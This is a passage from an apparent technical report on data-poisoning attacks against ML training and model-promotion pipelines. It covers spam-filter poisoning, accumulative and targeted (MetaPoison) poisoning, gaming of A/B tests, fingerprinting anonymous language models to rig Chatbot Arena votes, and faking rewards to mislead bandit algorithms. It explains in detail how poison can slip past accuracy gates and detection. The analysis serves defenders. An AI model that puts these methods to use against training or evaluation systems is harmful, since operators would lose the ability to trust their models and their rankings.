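Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that removes no emails. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both exceed the usual thresholds. The dynamic-threshold defence therefore resets the thresholds at each retraining. It trains a filter on half of the training set, scores the other half and calculates the following for each possible threshold t:

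g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate emails above t)

g(t) is the share of spam among the emails on the wrong side of t. The defence puts the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. Using g values of 0.10 and 0.90 instead gives a narrower "unsure" range.

Under the dictionary attack, the filter no longer marked legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker supplied just 1% of the training set. Users would have had to sort the spam themselves, which is close to what the attacker wanted. RONI is clearly better against this attack, provided the organisation has trusted mail to test with.

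### Emails that are harmless one at a time

RONI tests each candidate without the others, so it may accept many emails that are harmless individually but harmful together. In the made-up example, an email that reduced the number of correct answers by 0.2 would pass, and so would a thousand more like it. An attacker might exploit this by splitting a dictionary across many short emails. Nelson did not test that, because each of his dictionary emails contained the full word list.

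In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used coordinated poisoning to attack five filters that remove unusual points from training data. Some measure how far a point lies from the centre of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and another removes points that the model fits badly. The attacks place poisoned points close together, so each one has near neighbours and looks less unusual. An optimisation procedure then searches for the points that do the most harm without triggering the filters.

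With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier trained on Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

These results are only indirect evidence against RONI, which the researchers did not test. RONI tests whether a point lowers accuracy, so it might reject a harmful point that looks ordinary. Their attacker is also stronger than the SpamBayes attacker, because in the main experiments it knows the clean training data and controls the labels of the poisoned points. A spammer whose emails all end up labelled as spam could not carry out the same attack.

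Other studies did test RONI, and their results support the objection. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu and colleagues found that RONI was generally effective against attacks on overall accuracy but missed most of the poisoned samples that had little individual effect. It worked best when it removed the most harmful samples first and then lowered its threshold in stages. An attacker could respond by making each sample even less harmful. A variant called tRONI, which measures the effect on the attacker's targets, caught more of the poison. However, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender has to know those targets. The customer waiting for bids might guess them, but most organisations could not.

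*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), by Jagielski and colleagues, tested RONI on regression models, which predict quantities instead of classes. In some cases the model did worse with RONI than with no defence. They argue that RONI suits spam filters because one email can hold an entire dictionary, but that it does not work when each training point has little effect. A single bank transfer is described by a few attributes, so it is probably closer to one of these low-effect points than to a dictionary email.

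RONI can also reject honest data. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied it to federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. Updates from honest participants whose data covered only part of the problem did badly on a general validation set, so RONI flagged them as malicious. RONI was also not enough to stop an attacker who controlled many fake participants.

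Testing the finished model avoids part of the problem, because it measures the combined effect of all the training data. A promotion gate with a trusted holdout set would very likely catch a rise in errors from 3% to 24%, but it would not show which emails caused it.

### False reports to Gmail

Some evidence suggests that spammers have tried to poison real filters. Nelson reproduces emails from 2006, 2007 and 2010 that consist of jumbled words and advertise nothing. They resemble dictionary or focused attacks, and he suspects that some were such attacks. He says his colleagues did not see enough of them to poison the filter of a large provider such as Gmail.

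Large providers also learn from their users' reports, which gives spammers a way to change the labels. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts. The bots sent spam and voted "not spam" on spam that the accounts received. The paper calls this a vote gaming attack and explains that the false votes let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer.

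Elie Bursztein of Google gave a first-hand account of similar attempts against Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

His evidence is a single chart. He does not say in the text how many reports or accounts were involved, how Google established that the reports were malicious, or whether the filter let more spam through. The post is good evidence that the attempts took place, since Google could see the reports directly, but not that any succeeded. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so false labels in one part may not have been enough for an attack to succeed. Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user can contribute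 to the training data and checking a new classifier before launch.

An experiment with SpamBayes suggests how much damage wrong labels could do to a simpler filter. Nelson combined the headers of a spam email with the text of legitimate ones and assumed users would accept the results as legitimate. Before the attack, the filter missed about 10% of spam with those headers, counting unsure emails as missed. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training set, it missed more than 80%. Spammers targeting Gmail could obtain false labels more easily, by submitting the reports themselves, but they faced a much larger and more complex system.

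Bursztein's account is more than eight years old, but Gmail still uses reports from its users. Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail* says that Gmail identifies similar emails more efficiently as users report more spam. In late 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described new AI models for Gmail and again asked users to report suspicious messages. False reports could therefore still reach the filter, although Google's advice is not evidence that spammers are still sending them.

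## Updates that pass the accuracy check and still do harm

A promotion gate can catch poisoning that makes a model much less accurate overall, but it may miss poisoning that affects very few inputs or does no damage until after the test. Suppose the hypothetical bank promotes any challenger whose accuracy on a trusted holdout set is no more than one percentage point below the champion's. The bank allows this margin because two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score.

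### What a one-point margin lets through

The holdout set contains 10,000 transfers, and the champion classifies 9,700 of them correctly. A poisoned challenger makes the same decisions except on one kind of transfer, which makes up 0.1% of the traffic and so about ten transfers in the holdout set. Even if the champion gets all ten right and the challenger gets all ten wrong, the challenger still scores 96.9% to the champion's 97%, and the bank promotes it. With a million transfers a day, the new champion makes about 1,000 extra errors daily.

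A much smaller margin would block some good models. Suppose an unpoisoned challenger disagrees with the champion on 200 of the 10,000 transfers, and each model is equally likely to be right on each of those 200. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. With a margin of 0.1 points, the bank would reject about a fifth of challengers that are just as good as the champion.

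Accuracy is also a poor measure of fraud detection. If one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate and would easily beat the champion. Measuring recall separately prevents this, but the holdout set has only about ten frauds, and perhaps none of the type the attacker cares about. Testing each customer segment separately has the same limit. If an attack affects one transfer in 100,000, the holdout set has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

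Small losses can also add up, because the bank compares each challenger with the current champion. A challenger that is 0.9 points worse passes and becomes the standard for the next one. Ten such promotions would lower accuracy from 97% to 88%. This is the Boiling Frog attack applied to the gate, and a fixed minimum score would stop it.

### Accumulative poisoning

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang and colleagues delay the damage until after the accuracy check. They attacked image classifiers that update after every batch of 100 images. Earlier attacks on such models lowered accuracy a little with each batch, which gave a monitor time to stop the training. The new attack has two phases:

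1. In the accumulative phase, the attacker slightly alters the images in a series of batches. Accuracy stays within a normal range, but the updates make the model sensitive to one particular future batch.
2. In the trigger phase, that batch arrives and a single update sharply lowers the model's accuracy. The trigger batch can consist entirely of clean images.

Unlike a backdoor, the attack does its damage when the model trains on the trigger batch, and it affects inputs in general.

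The attack works by changing what the model learns from the trigger batch. A gradient describes how the model's loss, a measure of its error, would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch. The effect of one step on the validation data is approximately

change in validation loss ≈ −β × (validation gradient · trigger gradient)

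where β is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Normally the product is positive, so learning from new data also reduces the validation loss. The attacker wants it to be negative.

For example, a model might have two parameters and be trained with a step size of 0.1. If the validation gradient is (3, 1) and the trigger gradient is (2, 1), their dot product is 7, and a step on the trigger batch lowers the validation loss by 0.7. If the accumulative phase changes the trigger gradient to (−4, −2), the dot product becomes −14, and the same batch raises the loss by 1.4.

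The attacker's objective is therefore to

minimise (validation gradient · trigger gradient), subject to: validation loss after the accumulative phase ≤ original loss + γ

The limit γ is the deterioration the attacker expects the monitor to tolerate, like the bank's one-point margin. At each step, the attacker alters the images so that training on them moves the model partly in the direction of ordinary learning, which preserves accuracy, and partly in a direction that makes the product more negative. Giving more weight to the second direction increases the eventual damage but makes the preparation harder to hide.

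#### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The researchers first trained a model on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then simulated online learning, where the attacker alters images, and federated learning, where the attacker has more direct control because they alter participants' model updates. In the federated results below, the server limits the size of each update.

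| Training | Attack | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | None | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Online | Poisoned trigger only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online | Accumulative phase, clean trigger | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Online | Accumulative phase, optimised trigger | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Federated | Poisoned trigger only | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated | Accumulative phase, clean trigger | 82.1% | 27.7% |

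The fall to 27.7% therefore depends on the attacker controlling model updates. An attacker who could only alter images caused a fall of about 11 points, or 12 points when the researchers also raised the momentum, a training setting that an outsider cannot change.

The researchers again simulated federated learning, this time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Under one limit on update size, accuracy was 98% after a poisoned trigger alone, but 33% when 200 accumulative steps came before the trigger. With a limit ten times stricter, the steps and trigger together left accuracy at 51%.

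Without a limit on updates, a single malicious update could reduce the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, with no preparation, so the accumulative phase is mainly useful against a system that already restricts updates. The strictest limit kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 77% and 83%, but Pang and colleagues found that such limits also slow training.

#### What the attacker needs

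The attacker has to know the model's parameters after each update and what the trigger batch will contain, and needs some validation data and control over part of each batch. In the main online tests, the attacker altered every image during the accumulative phase. When the attacker controlled only 10% of each batch, an optimised trigger still lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.1%. The thief at the hypothetical bank cannot see the model's parameters and supplies far less than 10% of the data.

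The attack also requires the bank to make each update by fine-tuning the champion, so that the prepared parameters can carry over from one week to the next. If the bank instead trains every challenger from scratch on shuffled data, those parameters disappear and the attacker loses control of the order of the training examples.

A gate could catch the attack at either phase. In the federated experiment, the accumulative phase lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 82.1%, so a gate that allows a drop of at most one point would have rejected the prepared model. If the attacker had spread the phase over two promotions, each loss might have been small enough to pass. The trigger would then ruin the next challenger, and the gate would probably reject it, leaving the old champion in service. But the update might not be blocked, because the experiments measure accuracy immediately after the trigger, and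 later clean batches in the same training run might repair the model.

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) proposes recognising such poison from how the model changes during training. It reports that models still lost performance under every current defence, including its own.

### Newer tests of delayed harm

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) tested a related idea on continual learning, in which a model learns new data in stages without forgetting the old. Their models learned ten image classes one at a time. The researchers poisoned one stage and measured how well the model learned a later, clean stage.

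Their simplest attack mislabels examples of one class as a class the model has not yet seen. For example, the model learns that handwritten 2s are 9s before it sees any real 9s. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points across different pairs of digits, and by up to about 40 points on CIFAR-10.

The attacks closest to accumulative poisoning were less reliable. They use a copy of the model to make small changes to the images in one stage, and leave the later stage clean. One version is meant to make the two classes look alike to the model. With one learning method, it slightly reduced accuracy on the later class in five of eight tests but raised it by more than 20 points in another test. With a second method, accuracy rose in five of eight tests. Another version, which pushes the classes apart, reduced later learning by at most about 10 points, and often not at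 all.

Kluss and Bunzel argue that such attacks are hard to detect because the harm appears in data the model has not yet received. But the version that pushes classes apart also lowered accuracy on the poisoned class by up to 70 points, and a holdout set with clean examples of that class would reveal this drop before promotion. The study therefore supports the claim that poison in one update can impair a later clean one, but not the claim that an attacker can reliably do this unnoticed. Kluss and Bunzel did not repeat the experiments by Pang and colleagues.

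*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes an attacker with less access, who has one chance to alter the data stream and never sees the trained model. This attacker is closer to an outsider, although altering the stream still takes more access than adding samples to it.

How often the attacker poisons the training data also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* analyses a defence that checks each new task against earlier ones. Under the paper's assumptions about noise, the model still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. That condition could hold if an attacker poisoned 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000, but not if they poisoned every tenth task indefinitely.

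### Changing the answer for one image

Accumulative poisoning eventually damages the whole model. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) aims to change only the model's answer for one chosen image. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the model to classify one photograph of a bird as a dog. The attacker slightly alters some of the dog photographs in the training data but keeps their correct labels. The attacker doesn't alter the bird photograph, which need not be in the training data.

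The difficulty is to predict how a change to the dog photographs will affect a model that has not yet been trained. Training a complete model after every change would take too long, so MetaPoison looks only a short way ahead:

1. The attacker prepares 24 substitute models, each at a different stage of training.
2. Each substitute takes two more training steps on data that includes the altered dogs. The attacker then measures how far it still is from classifying the bird as a dog.
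3. The attacker averages the results and adjusts the dog photographs to bring the bird closer to the dog class. Limits on colour and brightness keep the changes hard to see.
4. The attacker repeats the process 60 times. Between rounds the substitutes continue training, and any that finish start again with new random parameters.

Using many substitutes keeps the poison from depending on the details of one model. When the researchers altered 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the model and the pair of classes. Overall accuracy hardly changed until they altered 10% of the images.

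These models started from random parameters. When the victim instead fine-tuned an existing model that the attacker knew, the attack succeeded every time with about 25 altered images. A bank's model may be easier to poison if the bank fine-tunes its champion instead of training from scratch, provided the attacker can obtain or imitate the champion.

#### The Google Cloud AutoML test

Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without revealing their design or training settings. They used their own models to alter dog photographs in CIFAR-10, then uploaded the dataset and trained 20 classifiers, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the training images altered, the service's classifier labeled the target bird a dog in more than 15% of trials. The altered images had little effect on validation accuracy.

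One misclassified bird in a holdout set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the target will usually not be in the set. RONI would probably miss the attack for the same reason. The researchers add that such an attack is hard to counter because the victim does not know which input to check.

The test shows that the poison could work on an unfamiliar commercial system, but the success rate is imprecise because there were only 20 trials. The researchers uploaded the entire training set themselves, while an outsider would first have to get 250 altered images into the data the operator collects. The test did not involve replacing a champion model or retraining repeatedly. The result demonstrates a mechanism, but it is from 2020 and does not establish that Google's current services are vulnerable.

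The attack may also be hard to apply to bank transfers. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and small changes to many of them are invisible. A customer can choose only a few attributes of a transfer, which leaves less room to hide poison.

In another test, the researchers altered images from the target's own class so that the model would no longer recognise the target as a member, which is closer to the thief's aim. A person might do this to a face-recognition system by submitting altered photographs of themselves. With 10% of the data poisoned, the model misclassified the target in 100% of trials when it was a bird and 95% when it was an aeroplane.

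### When validation data also chooses the settings

In all these examples, the validation data is clean. Engineers often train several versions of a model with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and keep the version that does best on validation data. An attacker who can also tamper with this data may influence which version becomes the challenger, as well as its final score.

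Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this choice for regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss:

total loss = loss on training data + (e^λ / 2) × sum of squared parameters

The hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the regularisation penalty. A strong penalty makes it harder for a few poisoned points to move the model's decision boundary, but it can also stop the model from learning real patterns. In an example with 32 clean training points, one poisoned point moved the boundary a long way without the penalty and only slightly with a strong one.

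The researchers treat the problem as a contest:

min over λ, max over poison: loss of the trained model on the trusted validation set

The model trains on the poisoned data. The attacker chooses the poison to make the model do badly on the validation set, and the defender chooses λ to limit the damage. In this worst case, the attacker knows everything about the system and can read the validation set but not change it.

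For each of three pairs of image classes, the researchers used 5,000 training images and a trusted set of 500 or 1,000. They poisoned up to 35% of the training data and compared several ways of setting λ:

- Without regularisation, poisoning greatly increased the error rate.
- With a λ chosen on clean data and then kept fixed, the attack was also very effective.
- With a large fixed λ, the model resisted poisoning better but made more errors when there was no attack.
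- With a λ chosen afresh on the trusted set, the error rate rose only moderately under attack, and the model did about as well on clean data as one without regularisation.

All four results are for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Neural networks benefited even more from choosing λ on the trusted set, though the researchers did not test them with a λ chosen on clean data. The best λ generally rose with the amount of poison, up to a point, so a pipeline that keeps last year's settings would miss this protection. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

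#### If the poison reaches the validation set

The protection depends on the validation set being clean. A common alternative is cross-validation, which divides one dataset into parts and uses each in turn to test a model trained on the others. If the dataset contains poison, the test data does too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the defender then loses the benefit of trusted data, though they did not experiment with a poisoned validation set.

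A made-up example shows how the choice could go wrong. Version A has a weak penalty and has fit the poisoned data, while version B has a strong penalty and is mostly unaffected by it. The attacker's false labels make up 10% of the contaminated validation set.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean samples | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement with the attacker's labels | 90% | 10% |
| Score on the trusted set | 90% | 95% |
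| Score on the contaminated set | 90% | 86.5% |

B ranks first on the trusted set, and A ranks first on the contaminated set. With these figures, the ranking changes once more than about 6% of the validation data is poisoned. The thief's 0.02% of all transfers would be far too little to change it, but a third of one customer's history could be enough if the bank tuned a separate model for each customer.

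Keeping the validation set secret may also help. In the experiments, a larger trusted set did not always favour the defender, because the attacker could also use it to design poison that worked on new data. With regularisation, a smaller set gave lower error rates on two of the three image problems, and a larger one did better on the third. An outsider who could not read the set could not use it to design poison.

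Even a secret, clean validation set would probably not stop MetaPoison, because a setting that minimises average error on that set may not protect a single image outside it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy and left targeted attacks to future work.

### When the trusted set grows old

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the trusted set represents the data the model will receive. They note that poor trusted data can limit the model's performance, but they did not test what happens as the set ages. The likely effects can be inferred from how the gate works.

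Suppose the hypothetical bank collected its holdout set before it introduced instant payments, which now make up 10% of transfers. It compares the champion with two possible challengers, one honest and one poisoned:

| | Champion | Honest challenger | Poisoned challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on older kinds of transfer | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy on instant payments | 60% | 90% | 20% |
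| Score on the old holdout set | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy on current traffic | 93.3% | 94.5% | 89.3% |
| Decision with a one-point margin | | Reject | Promote |

The bank rejects the better model and promotes the worse one, although nobody has tampered with the holdout set. An attacker who knew roughly when the bank collected that set could concentrate poisoned data on kinds of transfer that appeared later. Choosing λ on the old set would also favour values that suited the old traffic.

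The bank therefore has to add recent transfers, and some of those may come from the thief. If it picks 500 of the million daily transfers at random, about nine samples in ten will contain none of the thief's 200. If it instead picks the transfers that a drift detector ranks as most unusual, the thief can try to get transfers into the sample by making them look unusual.

Unreported frauds are still mislabeled in a random sample, so the bank also has to investigate the sample or wait for complaints. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but leaves the newest kinds of fraud out of the test.

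## Steering the live comparison between champion and challenger

An old holdout set cannot measure how a challenger handles new kinds of traffic, so operators often compare it with the champion on real users before promoting it. An outsider who has not poisoned the training data could still influence that decision by using the product and giving misleading feedback.

Operators have three main ways to choose between models on real traffic:

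- An A/B test usually splits users between the two models in fixed proportions until it ends.
- A bandit algorithm changes the proportions as results arrive, so that fewer users get the model that seems worse. Promotion then happens gradually, without a separate decision.
- Off-policy evaluation shows the challenger to nobody. It uses the champion's logs to estimate what would have happened if the challenger had made the decisions.

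A/B tests are the easiest to interpret but need a lot of traffic. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of ad placement systems, notes that traffic limits how many such tests a company can run. The other two methods need less traffic, but each gives some records much more influence than others.

### An A/B test with fake sessions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online shop tests a champion and a challenger model that answer customers' questions. A session succeeds if the customer clicks a button to say that the answer helped. Each model serves 5,000 honest sessions. The champion succeeds in 2,500 of them and the challenger in 2,400.

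The shop measures the strength of the result with

z = (challenger's success rate − champion's success rate) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of sessions per model and p is the success rate of both models together. If the models were equally good, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so many companies treat a value outside it as a real difference.

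An attacker now adds fake sessions from many accounts, and the random assignment splits them evenly between the two models. The attacker, who can tell which model answered, clicks the button for every answer from the challenger and none from the champion.

| Fake sessions | Champion | Challenger | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 of 5,000 (50.0%) | 2,400 of 5,000 (48.0%) | −2.00 |
| 200 | 2,500 of 5,100 (49.0%) | 2,500 of 5,100 (49.0%) | 0 |
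| 400 | 2,500 of 5,200 (48.1%) | 2,600 of 5,200 (50.0%) | 1.96 |

Adding 400 fake sessions, less than 4% of the total, turns a statistically significant win for the champion into a significant win for the challenger. An attacker who only wants an inconclusive result needs far fewer. The champion's lead in the real sessions is barely significant, so six fake sessions move z from −2.00 to −1.94, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

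In a larger test, the attacker needs more fake sessions but the same share of the total. To produce a tie, that share has to roughly equal the gap between the models, here 2%. The thief at the hypothetical bank makes 0.02% of transfers, so the thief could reverse only a gap of about 0.02 percentage points.

The attack fails if the attacker cannot tell the models apart. Suppose the attacker clicks the button in half of the 400 fake sessions, and the clicks are split evenly between the models. The champion then has 2,600 successes and the challenger 2,500, each in 5,200 sessions, so the champion still wins with a z of −1.96. If the attacker instead decides each click by tossing a coin, the champion's lead of 100 successes typically changes by only about 10.

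Such an attacker can still make the result less clear by adding noise, but halving z from −2 to −1 takes 30,000 fake sessions, three times the honest traffic. This would help an attacker who wants to keep the champion if the shop promotes a challenger only after a clear win.

Between these extremes, the number of fake sessions the attacker needs depends on how often they identify the model correctly. If they do so in a fraction a of sessions, each pair of fake sessions (one per model) moves the lead by 2a − 1 successes on average.

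| Models identified correctly | Fake sessions for a tie | Fake sessions for z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 400 |
| 95% | 222 | about 445 |
| 75% | 400 | about 810 |
| 60% | 1,000 | about 2,080 |
| 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

### Recognising which model answered

A search found no published attack on an ordinary A/B test. The closest experiments involve Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the vote to update the ranking.

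In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker could identify the anonymous models. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or developer more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models they report, but Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. They therefore collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models, using several hundred prompts. For each prompt, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a target model from the words in its answer. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using only the length of the answer gave the right result 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

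They then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes, assuming 95% accuracy. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes and 206,000 visits, because the site rarely picked the target model as one of the two to compare. An attacker on an A/B test would not waste visits this way, since every session goes to either the champion or the challenger.

In other respects, a shop's A/B test may be harder to attack. The researchers' attacker could query each model by name beforehand to train the classifier. An outsider usually cannot reach a challenger before the test, and the challenger may be a slightly changed copy of the champion. The outsider could still study the champion in advance and treat any unfamiliar answer as the challenger's. At the hypothetical bank, the thief could try a transfer that the champion always blocks. If it goes through, the challenger probably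 handled it.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack on the leaderboard. The site calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly shifts the target's position. An attacker who voted in every comparison could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes, whereas voting only in the target's own comparisons could take more than 10,000 visits to gain a single place. This method needs a ranking with many competitors, so it has no equivalent in a test of two models.

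### Honest votes on chosen questions

An attacker may not need to identify the models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes "strategic prompting", in which the attacker asks only the kind of question that the target model answers unusually well, then votes honestly. The target then wins more often than it would on ordinary traffic.

The researchers tested this on about 100,000 votes for 55 models from Chatbot Arena. For each target model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of past comparisons in that language. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, including one that went from 33rd to 18th after comparisons with Hungarian prompts were added. Adding as few as 500 comparisons changed some rankings. Because language is easy to monitor, they repeated the experiment with less obvious categories, such as whether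 a prompt called for creativity or mathematics, and still moved models by up to 14 places.

The same method should work in an A/B test. Suppose the challenger in the shop's test succeeds on 80% of questions about returns and the champion on 40%. An attacker who asks only about returns and always clicks honestly can produce a tie with 500 sessions and a significant win for the challenger with about 1,000. The attacker has to know where the challenger is strong, and someone who has poisoned its training data may know this. The thief at the bank could make more of the transfers that the new model has learned to accept.

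Neither hiding the models' identities nor searching for dishonest votes protects against this attack. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight. A shop could instead weight each type of question by the share of traffic it had before the test. If questions about returns normally make up 5% of traffic, they would count for 5% of the result however many the attacker asked. But the attacker could still choose favourable questions within each type.

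### Limits of detection in an A/B test

Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the price of their attack without defences at about $440, almost all of it for training the classifier. They express the cost with defences as

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

Requiring a login makes each account harder for an attacker to obtain, and limiting how often each account can vote increases the number of accounts the attacker needs. A puzzle that is hard for software to solve makes each action take more effort. If the shop in the example counted only one session per verified customer, the attacker would need 400 verified accounts instead of 400 sessions.

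An operator can also look for accounts whose votes are improbable. An honest customer who gets the champion succeeds half the time. If sessions are independent, about one such customer in 1,000 would report ten failures in a row, so an account with that record is worth investigating. But one in eight would report three failures in a row, so an attacker who uses each account three times would be hard to distinguish from honest customers.

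The researchers tested a similar method on simulated voters. It caught attackers who favoured the target and otherwise voted at random, but attackers who followed the public ranking whenever the target was absent easily avoided detection. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking exposed them again, because their votes matched its errors, but the more the ranking was falsified, the less useful it was to everyone else. A company that keeps its A/B results private has an advantage, since the attacker has no ranking to copy.

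All these leaderboard results come from simulations. The operators of Chatbot Arena told the researchers that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking.

### Why bandit algorithms are cheap to mislead

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward after each choice, such as 1 for a successful session and 0 for a failure. It has to use the option that looks best while still trying the others in case its estimates are wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Jun, Ma and colleagues attacked two popular algorithms that do this in different ways:

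- Epsilon-greedy usually picks the option with the best average reward so far. With a small probability, epsilon, it picks one at random. Epsilon often shrinks over time.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the highest total. The bonus is larger for options that it has tried less often.

The attacker wants the algorithm to choose a poor option, the target, almost every time. The attacker sits between the users and the algorithm, sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. Whenever the algorithm tries a different option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average safely below the target's. The attacker never changes the target's rewards.

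The cost of the attack is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. It grows slowly because a successful attack makes further changes rare. Suppose epsilon-greedy chooses between two options and explores with probability 1/t in round t. The expected number of random choices in T rounds is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

The algorithm picks an option at random about 12 times in 100,000 rounds and about 17 times in ten million. Half of these picks fall on the better option, so the attacker has to alter about six results in the first case and eight in the second. Each result must be changed by roughly the true gap between the two options, plus a margin for chance.

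UCB has no random choices, but its bonus leads to a similar result. Jun and colleagues use the rule

score = average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N)

where N is how often the algorithm has tried the option and σ describes how much the rewards vary. If the attacker keeps an option's average at least Δ below the target's, UCB returns to it only when the bonus makes up the difference. That requires 3σ√(ln t / N) to be at least Δ, so N cannot be much more than 9σ² ln t / Δ². With σ and Δ both equal to 0.1, the researchers' exact bound allows at most 147 tries in ten million rounds.

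The simulations fit the theory. In one test with 10,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy chose the worse option in 6 rounds without the attack and 9,994 with it. In a test with ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse option in 156 rounds without the attack and in all but two with it.

Making the target look better would take much more manipulation than making its rivals look worse, because the attacker would have to raise the reward every time the algorithm chose the target. After a successful attack, the algorithm chooses the target almost every time.

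Jun and colleagues also showed that if an attacker knows how long UCB will run, the total change they must make to the rewards can grow with √(ln T) instead of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million then raises that total by about 41% instead of doubling it. According to *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), Shiliang Zuo found attacks in 2024 for which this total matches a proven lower limit, both for UCB and for Thompson sampling, another common bandit algorithm. Other researchers extended the attack to algorithms that the attacker does not know.

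### From altered rewards to fake sessions

These results do not transfer directly to an outsider. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper can change the feedback of every genuine user and lower a reward by any amount. The researchers had in mind large systems that record choices and rewards in different places, where someone might alter the data as it moves between them. The thief at the bank has no such access and can only add sessions whose results stay within the normal range.

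Zeng and colleagues replaced this attacker with one who only adds fake records. Each record names an option and gives it a permitted reward, like a false restaurant review with one to five stars. The attacker waits until the algorithm has tried a rival option often enough, then adds poor ratings until its average falls below a cautious estimate of the target's average. The number needed is

fake records = records so far × (current average − desired average) / (desired average − lowest reward)

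For example, if an option has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 sessions, an attacker can lower its average to 40% by adding 250 fake failures (500 of 1,250). After 10,000 sessions at the same success rate, the attacker would need 2,500, so an early attack takes fewer fake failures.

The damage lasts because the algorithm then stops trying the rival model, so results from honest users can no longer correct its average. In an A/B test with fixed proportions, honest results keep arriving for both models and dilute the fake ones.

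The researchers tested UCB on ten films, using average ratings from the MovieLens collection to simulate whether viewers liked each one. The attacker wanted UCB to recommend the least popular film, and it did so 99.68% of the time across a million records. By the researchers' formula, the attacker waited until UCB had tried each of the other nine films 346 times, which accounts for nearly all the remaining choices. The attack depended on this timing, since the same number of fake records at random times raised the share to only 0.02%.

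Limiting how quickly the attacker could act made no visible difference. In a second version, the attacker could add at most ten fake records per film at a time and then had to wait, but UCB still chose the target 99.68% of the time. The attack also works with a more natural mixture of fake ratings instead of only the lowest possible ones, but it then takes more records. The experiment did not include a filter for suspicious feedback, so it shows only that a simple limit on batch size may not be enough.

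Zeng and colleagues also assume that a fake user can rate any option at any time, and this assumption matters more for promotion. On a website that compares two models, a visitor can rate only the model that answered, so an attacker who wants to lower the champion's average has to wait for the bandit to send fake sessions to the champion.

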